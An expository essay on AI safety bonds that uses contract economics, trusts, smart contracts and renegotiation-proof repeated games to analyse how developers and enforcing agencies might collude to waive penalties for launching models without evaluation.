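Economists found this problem in schemes for motivating teams. Suppose two companies build a product that will be worth $100 million if both do their best, but nobody can prove how hard either of them worked. Under a scheme Bengt Holmström proposed in 1982, each company might receive $50 million if the product reached its full value, while an outsider would take everything if it fell short, so neither company would dare to cut corners.

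The outsider, however, earns nothing unless a company works less hard than it should. It could therefore pay one company $60 million to slacken slightly, reducing the product's value to $99 million, and keep the remaining $39 million. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) showed that the outsider's incentive to make such a deal could defeat these schemes. It offered this as a reason why employers rely more on supervision, even though the schemes would save the cost of supervising.

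Baliga and Sjöström argue that an outsider can be useful even if it is corruptible. In their example, an architect and a builder both know how well each has worked, but a court does not. Under the contract, both report what happened. If their reports conflict, each pays a fine to the outsider.

A safety bond could use the same device for promises that only the developer and the agency can observe, such as a serious effort to fix the evaluator's findings. With only those two parties, no penalty can discourage both a false accusation and a false denial. With a charity as a third party, the bond could require the developer to pay the agency $100 million if both report a breach. If their reports conflict, the developer would pay the charity $110 million and the agency would pay the charity $10 million. A developer that had broken its promise would save $10 million by admitting it, and an agency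 that accused an honest developer would lose $10 million. The developer and the agency cannot cancel the fines without the charity, because the money belongs to it. They could still both tell the same lie, a problem that Baliga and Sjöström remove from their model with an extra round of messages.

The agency and the charity might conspire. The agency would make a false accusation, and the charity would collect $120 million in fines and secretly pass $50 million to the agency. Baliga and Sjöström show why this plan can fail, assuming that conspirators have access to the same kinds of contract as everyone else. If a secret deal can stay hidden from the judge who runs the original contract, then the reports and payments under the original contract can stay hidden from whoever enforces the secret deal. The charity can therefore keep the whole $120 million and deny that the agency ever made the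 accusation. The agency foresees this and does not take part.

In their version of the team problem, the outsider is also supposed to report any company that conspires with it. The reported company then pays a double fine, which the outsider and the other company split equally. Bull (2009), in *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production*, objects that the outsider earns the same amount whichever company it reports, so it has no particular reason to report its actual partner. The scheme also fits poorly with the common view that conspirators do not inform on each other.

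Bull's main objection is that adding the outsider achieves nothing in the team problem if a secret deal can depend on what people reported under the original contract or on the payments it required. The conspirators can then agree before the work begins that one will cut corners, and enforce their division of the fine. Bull thinks secret deals could usually depend on such facts, because court decisions, for example, tend to be public. The published version, Bull (2012), presents this as a complement to Baliga and Sjöström's analysis, since the two reach different results from different assumptions about what a secret deal can depend on.

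Bull's assumption seems to fit a real safety bond better. A bank would record the payment, the charity would probably have to report it in its accounts, and a public agency would have trouble keeping it secret. Hiding forfeitures to frustrate conspirators would also hide them from the public and other developers.

A statute could make a secret deal harder to enforce by voiding any promise to return forfeited money. Suppose the charity promises to give back $80 million of the $100 million bond if the developer launches and forfeits it. No court would enforce that promise, and the developer may not want to risk $80 million on the charity's goodwill. Baliga and Sjöström note that their result holds even more strongly if secret deals are harder to enforce than the original contract.

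A statute against such promises would not stop the developer from buying a release in August. That purchase requires much less trust, because the developer can pay when the charity signs. Baliga and Sjöström's model does not settle this case. In it, the outsider can make a secret deal with only one of the original parties, and they leave open what would happen if all three signed a new contract cancelling the old one. Ordinary contract law would probably enforce the new contract, so a ban on early releases would still be necessary.

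### Who should hold the claim?

No AI developer has yet posted a bond like this, so the comparison below is based only on judgement about incentives.

| Beneficiary | Reason to enforce | Knowledge of breaches | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety charity | Money, and often the evaluation itself | Limited, unless the evaluator reports to it | Low, unless the developer or its investors fund it |
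| Rival developer | Money, and a weaker competitor | Good | Low, but rivals can exchange favours |
| Liability insurer | Money, and fewer claims to pay | Good, if it can inspect the developer's records | High, because the developer is a customer |
| People exposed to the harm | Their own safety, and compensation | Poor | Usually low |

A charity with a safety mission is probably the best of these, provided the evaluator has to tell it when each report is ready. Otherwise, it would see a launch in the news but might not know whether the report had arrived. Its finances also need checking, because a charity that owns shares in the company gains less from a forfeited bond. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI. If it received $100 million forfeited by the company, its shares would lose about $26 million in value, leaving it only about $74 million better off.

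A charity, like an agency that keeps the money, may bring weak claims. A small charity might be unable to afford the $20 million charge suggested earlier for failed claims, so it would need a backer or have to give up some good cases.

A rival developer would notice a breach quickly and have strong reason to pursue it. It might also help cause one, perhaps by booking so much of the evaluator's time that its competitor could not get a report. Courts and the public may also distrust its motives. OpenAI, for example, called Musk's lawsuit harassment.

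Two rivals that are beneficiaries of each other's bonds can be too lenient with each other. If both launch without an evaluation, each owes the other $100 million and the debts cancel out. Neither has to pay a bribe or sign anything before the launches. A bond between rivals should therefore send at least part of the money to someone other than the rival.

An insurer that covers damage caused by the developer's models has a financial interest in the evaluation. If skipping it raised the chance of a $2 billion claim by two percentage points, the insurer's expected loss would rise by $40 million, and it would want at least that much to consent to an early release. The insurer may also have a right to inspect the developer's records. But the developer can threaten to buy its insurance elsewhere. That threat might work if the penalty is small, but a $100 million forfeiture should exceed the insurer's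 profit on most policies.

The people exposed to the harm have the strongest moral claim to the money, but they would probably find it hardest to collect. A patient whose hospital might suffer a cyberattack cannot know whether an evaluator has finished its work. A large group would be harder to buy off than one charity, but would also have more trouble organising a claim. Naming a few hospitals in the bond would clarify their legal position, although a hospital that relied on the developer's software might hesitate to sue.

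The bond could also require more than one party to consent to a release before a breach. For example, an early launch might gain the developer $60 million, while the evaluation is worth $25 million to the charity and $40 million to the insurer. The charity alone might accept $30 million for a release, but the developer would have to pay the two together at least $65 million, so no deal would be worthwhile. But if both could veto every change to the bond, either could demand money for agreeing to move the deadline after a flood, even if the delay did that party no harm.

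## Can a trust or automatic payment remove the power to waive?

A developer can bargain with a charity because somebody at the charity can sign a release. Davis describes a way to give the money to a trustee who has no power to do so. A trustee holds property for the benefit of other people and must follow the terms of the trust. Davis designed this "representative trustee technique" to stop two companies from amending an ordinary contract, so a safety bond would need a modified version. Alternatively, a computer program could make the payment, so that nobody has to decide anything after a breach.

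### How the representative trustee works

The parties sign an ordinary contract and add these terms:

1. Anyone who gains from a later amendment must pay the whole gain to a trust.
2. The trust has a large number of beneficiaries, such as every member of a local business association. They do not have to sign anything.
3. The trustee must claim the money and cannot waive the claim.
4. The trust is irrevocable, and the beneficiaries cannot transfer their interests.
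5. A party that loses by an amendment gets part of whatever the trustee recovers, as a reward for reporting it. It cannot sign this reward away.

Changing an American trust usually requires the consent of its creator and all the beneficiaries. Davis suggests having a company create the trust and then dissolve, so that nobody can obtain the company's consent.

In his main example, a software company agrees to supply a retailer with a program for $100,000, then considers asking for $150,000 because its costs have risen. A retailer that needs the program might agree, but the trustee could then claim the extra $50,000 from the company. The retailer would wait until the company could no longer threaten to withhold the program, then report the amendment to collect its reward. The company foresees this, so it does not ask for more.

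The trust also protects the software company. If the retailer rejected a price of $100,000 and bargained it down to $25,000, the trustee could claim the $75,000 the retailer saved. In Maskin and Moore's example, this kind of bargaining discouraged investment.

In another version, the contract pays the software company $10 for each customer, and the parties later replace this with a fixed fee of $100,000. Whichever side turns out to have gained from the change owes that gain to the trust, while the other side bears its loss. A similar clause could discourage a developer and an agency from replacing an outcome-based bond with a fixed fee before anyone knows the outcome.

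Davis prefers a trust to a simple list of third-party beneficiaries because a long list of beneficiaries may never sue. If 200 charities each had a claim to $500,000, each might wait for another to pay for the first lawsuit. They could bring a class action, but its lawyers could settle on everyone's behalf with a court's approval, so the developer would again have someone to bargain with. A trustee can sue for all the beneficiaries without the power to settle. If the trustee fails to act, any beneficiary can take it to court. If it signs a release anyway, the parties cannot rely on the release, because they knew that signing it broke the terms of the trust.

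### Would a court enforce it?

A judge might call the trust a sham that evades Cardozo's rule that people who make a contract may unmake it. Davis replies that the trust leaves the amendment valid and only removes the profit from making it. He adds that Cardozo objected to two parties destroying their own power to amend, whereas American and English law both let them give a third party a right they cannot revoke. The trustee need not give anything in return for the promise, because third-party beneficiaries can enforce promises without doing so.

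The objection about penalties is more serious for a safety bond. American courts refuse to enforce a payment for breach of contract that exceeds the other side's loss. In the software example, one side gains the same $50,000 that the other loses, so Davis thinks courts would enforce the payment. If an agency that keeps forfeited money forgives $100 million, its loss also matches the developer's gain. But if the money would have gone to the treasury, the agency loses little by forgiving it, and a judge might treat the trustee's claim as a penalty.

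The same doctrine could threaten the bond itself, because an agency may be unable to prove that a missing report caused it any financial loss. A statute authorising the bond would be the safest answer.

Davis found no court decision directly on the technique and no sign that anyone had used it, though he asked lawyers and economists at his talks and a small group of senior corporate lawyers in New York. He doubts that drafting costs explain this, because the extra terms are short. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation, since Canadian lawyers were already using most of the technique's parts. When Canadian companies sold loans to investors through a trust, they often named all the members of an organisation such as the local United Way, a charity network, as beneficiaries. The law there lets beneficiaries end a trust if they all agree, which was unlikely with so many people. Davis sees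 the lack of use as further evidence that few companies want a contract they cannot change.

### A trust for the invented bond

Davis's trust can claim money only if the parties make a binding change to their contract. He acknowledges that the trust could not act if one party declined to sue the other. It would therefore receive nothing if the agency never sent the bank a notice of breach.

The parties could solve this by making the breach itself trigger the payment. The bank would owe the trust the $100 million once the developer launched without a report, and the trustee would send the notice. But this would not protect against an amendment made before the breach, as the table shows.

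| Event | If the trust is paid on amendment | If the trust is paid on breach |
|---|---|---|
| In August, the agency moves the deadline, which saves the developer $60 million | Trustee claims $60 million | Trustee has no claim |
| In October, the agency signs a release for $20 million | Trustee claims the $80 million that the developer saved | Trustee claims $100 million |
| In October, the agency does nothing | Trustee has no claim | Trustee claims $100 million |

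A bond could use both triggers, as long as the trustee could not collect twice for the same launch. The agency then could not give the developer anything worth paying for.

The combination would be harsh on a developer whose evaluator had been flooded. Davis notes that American courts can modify a trust when unforeseen circumstances would otherwise defeat its purpose. A judge might therefore allow a new deadline after a flood, but should be less willing to allow one if the developer's reason was that a competitor was about to launch, since the bond exists to resist that pressure. The parties could also limit the trustee's claim to the developer's net gain, which might be small if the developer accepted a stricter test in return for six more weeks.

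Davis argues that the cost of negotiating with every beneficiary may prevent a deal, but this depends on how many beneficiaries the trust has. Suppose it has 200, all charities, and the developer gains $60 million by launching early. The developer could offer each charity up to $300,000 for its consent, and it would hardly cost that much to contact a charity and get a signature. With 10,000 beneficiaries, the developer could offer at most $6,000 each, so the cost of negotiating would be more of an obstacle.

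Davis also expects some beneficiaries to hold out for a larger share, but Boukouras's claim holders sell cheaply because they know that one refusal would stop the deal. Which happens probably depends on whether the developer can make a convincing final offer. Terms that do not depend on this are safer, so Davis would stop beneficiaries from transferring their interests. Otherwise, the developer could buy charities' shares, launch, forfeit the bond and collect the money through those charities.

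The trustee needs money to sue and a way to discover breaches, so the bond should cover the trustee's costs and require the evaluator to send the trustee every report. A trustee that can never settle would have to take weak cases to trial, because its beneficiaries might sue it for dropping them. Letting it settle with a judge's approval, as an agency might, would reduce this problem but allow the developer to bargain for a settlement.

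### Do more creditors make a penalty harder to forgive?

Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, ask how many lenders a company should have. Having several lenders makes renegotiation after a default less efficient, which discourages a company from defaulting when it could afford to pay. But it also makes renegotiation harder when the default is beyond the manager's control. The best number balances these effects and depends partly on the company's credit rating and the market for its assets.

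Requiring more parties to consent to a waiver can raise the penalty, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a forfeiture will happen by default, would cost the developer $120 million, and would bring nothing to the people who could stop it. If only one agency must consent, and it and the developer split the $120 million saving equally, the developer pays $60 million, which equals its gain from launching early. If two agencies must consent and all three parties take equal shares, the developer pays $80 million. With five agencies and equal shares, it pays $100 million.

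Equal shares are a strong assumption, though. A developer that could make a final offer to all five agencies might pay them almost nothing, as in Boukouras's argument. The agencies might also fail to agree among themselves, and then the developer would lose the full $120 million. A large developer with several evaluators to choose from should seldom breach by accident, so several vetoes would suit it better than they would suit a start-up that depends on one evaluator.

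*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) gives another explanation for the effect of spreading credit. In its bank loan example, the lender rescues bad projects because it has a second dollar to lend. If it has no more money, the entrepreneur has to find a new lender, who knows less about the project. The first lender can use its better knowledge to keep some of the profit from the rescue. This makes refinancing less attractive to the new lender, so entrepreneurs with bad projects are less likely to apply for the original loan.

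For a safety bond, this suggests choosing an obligee that cannot afford to reimburse the developer. If a forfeited $90 million has gone to a trust, an agency with a $40 million budget cannot repay the developer on its own. The agency would have to ask the treasury or the legislature for the money, and they may know less about the developer and will probably ask difficult questions.

Spreading credit also has a drawback. Dewatripont and Maskin find that it favors short-term returns too much, because some good projects also need a second round of funding before they pay off. A safety project could face the same problem if it was going well but needed more time than the bond allowed.

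Roberts and Sufi found that in ordinary lending, the number of lenders was barely related to whether the parties renegotiated, which gives little support to the idea that adding veto holders makes renegotiation less likely.

### How borrowers get round a unanimous vote

The Trust Indenture Act of 1939 protects American bondholders in much the same way. A company generally cannot reduce or postpone what it owes a bondholder without that bondholder's consent, even if the other bondholders agree to the change. Davis notes that bankruptcy law can still override this protection.

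National governments have no bankruptcy court, so a unanimous-consent requirement in a sovereign bond should be harder to escape. Davis reports that some scholars think such clauses were meant to discourage governments from bluffing about their ability to pay. Others think the clauses got into the contracts by chance and survived through inertia, partly because they seemed to make amendment difficult but not impossible.

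Borrowers have found ways around them. In an exit consent, the borrower offers to exchange old bonds for new ones, but bondholders who accept must first vote to remove some of the old bonds' other protections. A bondholder who refuses keeps the right to payment, but may end up with a bond that is riskier and harder to sell. A Delaware court allowed a company to use this method in 1986.

Education Management, an American company that ran colleges, went further with a deal in which its secured lenders would take over its assets and transfer them to a new subsidiary. Any bondholder who refused the deal would be left with a claim against a company with no assets. In 2017 a divided federal appeals court held that the deal did not violate the Trust Indenture Act, because the Act forbids only formal changes to the core payment terms.

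In *Collateral Renegotiation and the Value of Diffusely Held Debt*, Hege and Mellabarral model a company that exploits its creditors' inability to coordinate. The company makes a series of exchange offers, each of which pledges more of its assets as collateral. This gradually reduces the unpledged assets that the creditors originally had a claim to, until none are left. Having many creditors can therefore help a debtor that is able to set them against each other.

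Holding the developer's $100 million in escrow protects it from the trick with the empty company, but something like the exit consent could still happen. The developer and the agency could leave the trustee's right to the money untouched and redefine "evaluation" to include a two-page summary. The terms should therefore protect the definitions and the choice of evaluator as well as the payment.

Governments have also replaced unanimity with majority voting. Since 2003 most new sovereign bonds under New York law have had collective action clauses, which typically let holders of 75 per cent of a bond change the payment terms for everybody. In 2012 Greece's parliament imposed majority voting on existing bonds under Greek law. If three-quarters of the 200 charities could bind the rest, the developer would need only 150 signatures, so no single charity could hold out.

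A debtor may also buy back the claims. Ecuador stopped paying interest on two of its bonds in 2008 and 2009, then bought back about 91 per cent of them at 35 cents on the dollar. An investor who expects to get nothing from a defaulting government may accept 35 cents, and a charity that expects the developer to comply may accept even less. Unlike bondholders, the beneficiaries of a safety trust do not need the right to sell their claims.

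Argentina's experience shows that determined holdouts can succeed. After it defaulted in 2001, holders of about 93 per cent of the defaulted debt accepted its exchange offers in 2005 and 2010. Some of the remaining holders, including investment funds that had bought bonds cheaply, kept suing until Argentina agreed to large settlements in 2016. They had a strong financial reason to persist for years, which many small charities would lack.

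### Paying by computer program

An escrow account can pay by default, but a bank will normally follow joint instructions from the parties that hired it. If the developer and the agency both write to the bank the day before the payment is due, the bank will return the money unless the contract also requires the trustee's consent.

In *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, Holden and Malani (2019) propose removing the bank. They argue that a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can impose a penalty that neither the parties nor a court can undo. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept on many computers, so no single person can alter it.

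They first imagine a machine that burns the cash inside it if its owner breaks a promise, or if anyone, including a judge, tries to switch it off. A smart contract could do much the same with digital money. In their example, Apple buys glass from the manufacturer Corning and promises to make only one final price offer. If the program detects a second offer, it takes a penalty from Apple's account, sends it to randomly generated accounts, and publishes the keys to those accounts so that any stranger can take the money. They compare this to announcing the location of a pile of cash on a Manhattan street corner.

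Apple and Corning would not know whom to bribe, because nobody knows who will get the money. Holden and Malani also think a court would be powerless, because it could not reverse the payment, and if it ordered Corning to compensate Apple, the program could increase Apple's penalty by the same amount. Malani advised a company that used blockchain technology, and both men had consulted for a start-up in the field. They say neither relationship affects the argument.

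A public agency would have trouble justifying giving $100 million to strangers, some of whom might be criminals. The developer could also use its own computers to compete for the money. It would be better for the program to pay a named trust, because the trustee has no power to waive the penalty, and that is enough to prevent a bargain.

Choosing a currency is also difficult. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, lost about two-thirds of its value in 2022, which would have reduced a $100 million bond to about $33 million. Some digital currencies hold steady against the dollar, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them, and courts can order those companies to do so.

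The program also needs a way to detect a breach. Holden and Malani would give it access to the parties' bank accounts and messages, but they concede that this would miss private conversations and that some banks might not allow access. For a safety bond, someone has to notify the program when the developer launched a model and whether the evaluator had reported. If only the evaluator can do this, the evaluator can waive the penalty by staying silent. The program could instead accept a notice from any two of, say, five organisations. The developer would then have to silence four of them to block the penalty, but two careless or hostile ones could wrongly trigger a forfeiture.

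### When Ethereum changed the record

In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Its published terms gave the code priority over any description of what it was meant to do. On 17 June an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, by exploiting a flaw that allowed repeated withdrawals before the program updated the balance. The code held the ether in a separate fund for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to react before the attacker could spend it.

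On 20 July most of the computers on the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract that let investors reclaim it. Some users objected that this broke the main promise of a blockchain and continued the original record as a separate network called Ethereum Classic.

Holden and Malani say that nobody can undo a payment without controlling most of a network's computing power or currency. The DAO's investors did not have that control, but enough other people agreed to help them. A smart contract can therefore be reversed if enough of the network's users are willing.

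A network's users are usually unwilling to return locked funds. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that other people's accounts depended on, which froze about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. The owners asked for a rescue but did not get one. The DAO's funds were recovered, but it had held about one-seventh of all ether, so many more users had a stake in the outcome. A single developer's $100 million bond would be a tiny share of the network's value, so a request to return it would probably fail.

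The frozen accounts also show the danger of code that nobody can correct. Holden and Malani give the example of a program that treats an accidental email as a final offer. A program could likewise collect a safety bond from a developer that had complied, because of a faulty report. The parties could give someone a key to correct errors, but that person could also use it to grant a waiver.

### A deal before the payment, or a refund afterwards

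Even if nobody can change the program, the parties have two opportunities to make a deal. The first is before the payment runs. If it runs a month after the launch, they have that month to look for a way to avoid it. Immediate payment removes the delay, but it also removes the chance to catch a mistake before the money moves.

Immediate payment doesn't prevent a deal made before the launch. In August, the developer could pay the evaluator to sign an empty report, and the program would accept it just as it would a real one. The agency would know the report was worthless, but might keep quiet in return for a favour. Preventing this would require an independent check of the report's quality, which involves some human judgement.

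The second opportunity comes after the payment, when the obligee can return the money. Holden and Malani discuss a similar trick in their glass example, where Apple pays Corning the full contract price, then recovers the difference through a discount on a second purchase. They suggest penalising any second purchase at a lower price, but admit that this could also punish a discount Corning gave because its costs had fallen.

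For a safety bond, it matters whether the refund is agreed before or after the bank pays. Suppose the agency keeps the forfeited $100 million and nobody has promised a refund. Once the bank has paid, returning $60 million would leave the agency $60 million poorer. The public forfeiture has already hurt the developer's reputation and used the agency's staff time, and a refund can't recover either. The agency might still give money back if the developer was close to collapse or had something valuable to offer, but it would have to take an active and visible step, whereas waiving the original claim might have needed only silence.

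A refund promised in August is more dangerous, because the developer can take it into account before launching. The figures from the earlier examples show how large the refund would have to be:

| | Developer ($ million) | Agency ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Early launch | +60 | −30 (loss of the evaluation) |
| Forfeiture | −100 | +100 |
| Other costs of a public forfeiture | −20 | −5 |
| Result without a refund | −60 | +65 |

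Any refund between $60 million and $65 million would leave both better off than if the developer had waited for the report. Their combined gain is only $5 million, compared with $30 million if the agency could sell its permission in August and avoid a public forfeiture. If the agency valued the evaluation at more than $35 million, no refund would benefit both sides. Automatic payment therefore discourages some deals even when it can't prevent a refund, because the two sides still bear the costs of the forfeiture.

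An agency that cared only about money would be easier to persuade, since it would gain from any refund below $95 million. The bond could guard against this by adapting Davis's clause again, so that the trustee could claim anything the agency paid the developer in the next five years. This would work well for cash but less well for a research grant, because the developer may do real work for it. If a $90 million grant paid for research worth $70 million, the trustee should receive only the $20 million difference, and somebody would have to estimate it. The agency could also compensate the developer by approving its next model faster, which has no obvious price.

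Boukouras argues that secret promises are less of a worry if court hearings are public, because a party can break one without fear of a lawsuit. The other side would have to reveal the agreement to enforce it. A developer that sued for its $60 million refund would show the trustee where to find the money, so it would have to rely on the agency's goodwill.

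## Can an enforcer's reputation prevent a waiver?

An agency may collect a bond at a loss because other developers are watching. In the earlier case where forfeited money goes to the treasury, claiming the bond costs the agency $5 million. If no developer would ever post another bond, the agency would gain nothing in return, so it would ignore the September launch. But suppose another developer will face the same temptation next year, and the agency values that developer's evaluation at $30 million. Leaving aside the delay, the agency gains by claiming the bond now if doing so raises the chance of next year's evaluation by more than about 17 percentage points.

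Schelling pointed out that someone who bargains with several opponents can convincingly refuse a concession to one of them, because the others would demand it too. He thought this could also work with a single opponent if the two would meet again.

A reputation for strictness is worth less to an agency that can sell waivers. In the earlier example of forfeiture by default, the developer paid the agency $20 million for a waiver. Refusing that offer and enforcing the bond would cost the agency $25 million. Each later case would then bring it an evaluation worth $30 million if developers believe it is strict, or another $20 million payment if they believe it is lenient. A strict reputation is therefore worth only $10 million per case, so the agency needs at least three later cases to justify enforcing the bond. Forbidding it to accept payments would make that reputation easier to maintain.

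An enforcer that expects to handle future cases may still waive a penalty. The European Commission, for example, recommended cancelling the fines on Spain and Portugal even though it expected to go on policing deficits.

### Agreeing to forget the past

Economists study such relationships as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can punish each other for past behaviour. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) objected that many of these punishments hurt both players, who may therefore agree to skip them.

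Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers, A and B, promise each other to wait for an evaluator before every launch. The story is invented, but the payoffs are Farrell and Maskin's, with A's first:

| | B waits | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A launches early** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, each developer does better by launching early whatever the other does, so both launch early and get nothing. If they expect to play many rounds, they could threaten to both launch early forever after any breach. A developer that broke its promise would then gain 1 immediately and lose 2 in every later round.

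Once A has launched early, B has little reason to carry out the threat. If B did, both would get 0 in every round instead of the 2 they could get by starting again. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) describes one player proposing to overlook the breach "just this once". If A expects B to agree, A can breach without being punished. B can reason in the same way, so neither can rely on the other's promise to wait.

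Farrell and Maskin therefore set a stricter standard for threats than the usual one, subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that no player would want to abandon alone at any point, even after someone has cheated. The part of the plans from a given point onward is called a continuation equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin call such plans weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation equilibrium is strictly better for both players than another one in the same plans. The threat to launch early forever fails this test, because both developers would rather return to the part of the plan in which they wait.

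Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989). The condition is weak because it compares the plans only with each other. Two developers that always launch early satisfy it, because their plans include nothing better to return to. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof plans be better for both players, but in some games no plans meet this requirement.

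### A punishment that the punisher prefers

The developers can fix their agreement by making the offender bear the punishment. If A launches early, A waits for its evaluator in the next round while B launches early. Then both go back to waiting. The table compares this punishment with the alternatives.

| | Round 1 (A, B) | Round 2 (A, B) | Each later round (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaches | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
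| A breaches and B forgives it | 3, −1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A breaches and both launch early forever | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A breaches and does penance | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

A gains 1 by breaching and loses 3 during the penance. If A asks B to overlook the breach, B will refuse, because B gets 3 from the penance and only 2 from starting again at once. A will do the penance because refusing would only postpone it. If A launched early in round 2 as well, it would get 0 instead of −1, but it would then have to do penance in round 3, when it could have been getting 2.

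The penance works as long as a payoff in the next round is worth at least a third as much as the same payoff now. The threat to launch early forever needs the same patience, so in this game the developers lose nothing by choosing a punishment that they will not renegotiate. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed this using an equilibrium in which the punisher always profits from punishing. Farrell and Maskin had claimed the opposite in early drafts, and they acknowledged his correction in their reply.

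*Renegotiation in repeated games* also gives a more general condition for patient players. Roughly, a punishment must hold the offender below its normal payoff even if the offender resists, while the punisher gets at least its own normal payoff. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and corrected it by making the conditions slightly more demanding. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), which studies repeated games of communication, also requires that the punisher not lose by punishing.

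This condition can be hard to meet. Farrell and Maskin consider two companies that sell the same product and secretly agree to keep the price high. To share the whole monopoly profit in a way that survives renegotiation, each must get almost a third of it. A company with a smaller share has little to lose, so its partner could punish it only with price cuts so deep that the partner would earn less than usual.

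A punishment can also stop working as a relationship grows. Ray's lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) describe a lender that chooses which of two projects a borrower may invest in. The lender earns the same interest on either, but one is better for the borrower. Suppose, using invented figures, that the better project returns 30 per cent and the worse one 10 per cent, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and a borrower that defaults pays a fixed penalty of $11 million. The lender can safely lend $10 million relying on the penalty alone. If there will be one more loan, the lender can also threaten to choose the worse project for that loan, which would cost the borrower $2 million, so it can safely lend about $11.8 million now.

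The safe amount grows with the number of loans still to come, until it is too large for the worse project to absorb. Choosing that project would then cost the lender interest, so both sides would prefer the better one, and the threat disappears. In a game one round longer, the first loan must fall back to $10 million. A safety agency could lose its threats in the same way if it came to depend on a developer. It might be able to threaten a small developer with slower approvals without harming itself, but not a company whose models the government uses every day.

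### What the penance suggests for a bond

Farrell and Maskin's players cannot pay each other to change the plan. If they could, the penance would be less secure, because the two developers together get only 2 in that round instead of 4. A could offer B slightly more than 1 to skip the penance. If A bargained well and valued next round's payoffs at 90 per cent of today's, a payment of 1.05 next round would cost it 0.945 in today's terms, less than the 1 it gained by breaching.

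A cash penalty of 2, paid to B from an escrow account, avoids this problem. Both developers go on waiting for their evaluators, so the punishment wastes nothing, and B loses 2 if it forgives A for free. A safety bond should therefore pay the enforcer for enforcing it.

In the invented bond, a claim costs the agency $5 million, so the agency gains from a forfeiture if it values the $100 million at more than 5 per cent of face value. It would then refuse to waive the penalty for nothing, but it might still sell a waiver for a low price. That is why in the earlier model the agency had to value the money at more than half of face value.

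The same reasoning helps show when an agency's reputation can survive a waiver. Suppose the agency forgives one developer and asks the others to treat it as an exception. If each expects to gain $60 million by launching early and being forgiven too, none has a reason to agree. By refusing, they punish the agency and profit from doing so, as B does during the penance, so the agency has good reason to fear the first waiver.

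The agency has less to fear from waiving a penalty if the developers want it to be strict. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers do better if both wait than if both launch early, so they may be glad to accept the agency's explanation and carry on. That would preserve their cooperation this time, but each would have learned that a breach can go unpunished. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions of renegotiation-proofness suit games with more than two players, because some players could make a deal without the others.

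Farrell and Maskin describe work by DeMarzo in which any player can insist on returning to the original plan at any time. Far more agreements survive renegotiation under that rule. In a bond, a trustee with a duty to follow the written terms could be the one who insists on them.

### A market for incorruptible outsiders

An agency without a reputation could rely on somebody else's. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that if a reputation for refusing bribes is valuable enough, a "market" may develop for third parties known for their integrity.

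Schelling had used a similar idea to explain why an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver can. The driver may accept a low settlement because one accident is not worth a trial. The company will have to settle many more accidents, and a reputation for backing down would cost it money in all of them.

Suppose a trust company must sign any waiver of the bond and receives none of the forfeited money. It earns a profit of $1 million a year from each of ten clients, so the business is worth about $100 million if it discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year. If a corrupt waiver would drive away all its clients, the company will want at least $100 million to sign one. The developer would gain only $60 million by launching early, so it would not pay that much, and the bond still deters it even though the trust company is open to bribery. The table shows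 what happens if the company has fewer clients, can hide a waiver, or depends on the developer.

| Situation | Smallest bribe the trust company would accept ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Ten equal clients, and every corrupt waiver becomes public | 100 |
| Only five clients | 50 |
| Clients discover only half of corrupt waivers | 50 |
| The developer supplies half of the profit and will leave if the company refuses | 50 |

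In the last three cases, a developer that bargained well could buy a waiver and still profit from the launch. The bond could make waivers more visible by requiring the bank to publish every notice, payment and release. Since an enforcer can waive a penalty by doing nothing, the evaluator should also publish the date of each report, so outsiders can compare it with the launch date.

The table assumes that clients want a strict trust company. A developer that posts a bond to win its customers' trust probably does. But one that posts a bond only because the law requires it would prefer a lenient company, and might even choose one because it had granted a corrupt waiver. The developer should therefore not choose who judges it. A regulator could assign the trust company and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to, but the company would then depend on the regulator and might hesitate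 to refuse a waiver the regulator wanted.

### When developers cannot see the agency's resolve

A new agency has no record of enforcement, so even if it is determined to enforce penalties, developers may not believe it will. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (2026), Li found that a reliable borrower gets no better terms than an unreliable one if investors cannot tell them apart.

Another of Li's numerical examples shows why partial trust breaks down. Four in five borrowers are reliable, but every borrower offers 50 per cent interest, and investors lend each one 0.2, in the model's units. The reliable borrowers repay 0.3, while the others default and lose assets worth 0.1. If a reliable borrower instead offered slightly less than 20 per cent, an unreliable one would gain nothing by copying the offer, because it never pays the interest and would receive a slightly smaller loan. Investors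 should therefore infer that the borrower is reliable and lend almost 0.2. The reliable borrower's gain would rise from 0.1 to about 0.16, so it abandons the original offer.

This reasoning leaves only one possible outcome, in which every borrower offers about 9 per cent and borrows about 0.09, which even the unreliable ones will repay. All the borrowers and investors are worse off than they were at 50 per cent.

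The analogy with an agency is loose, but the example suggests that developers may doubt that a new agency is strict, even if it and most other agencies are.

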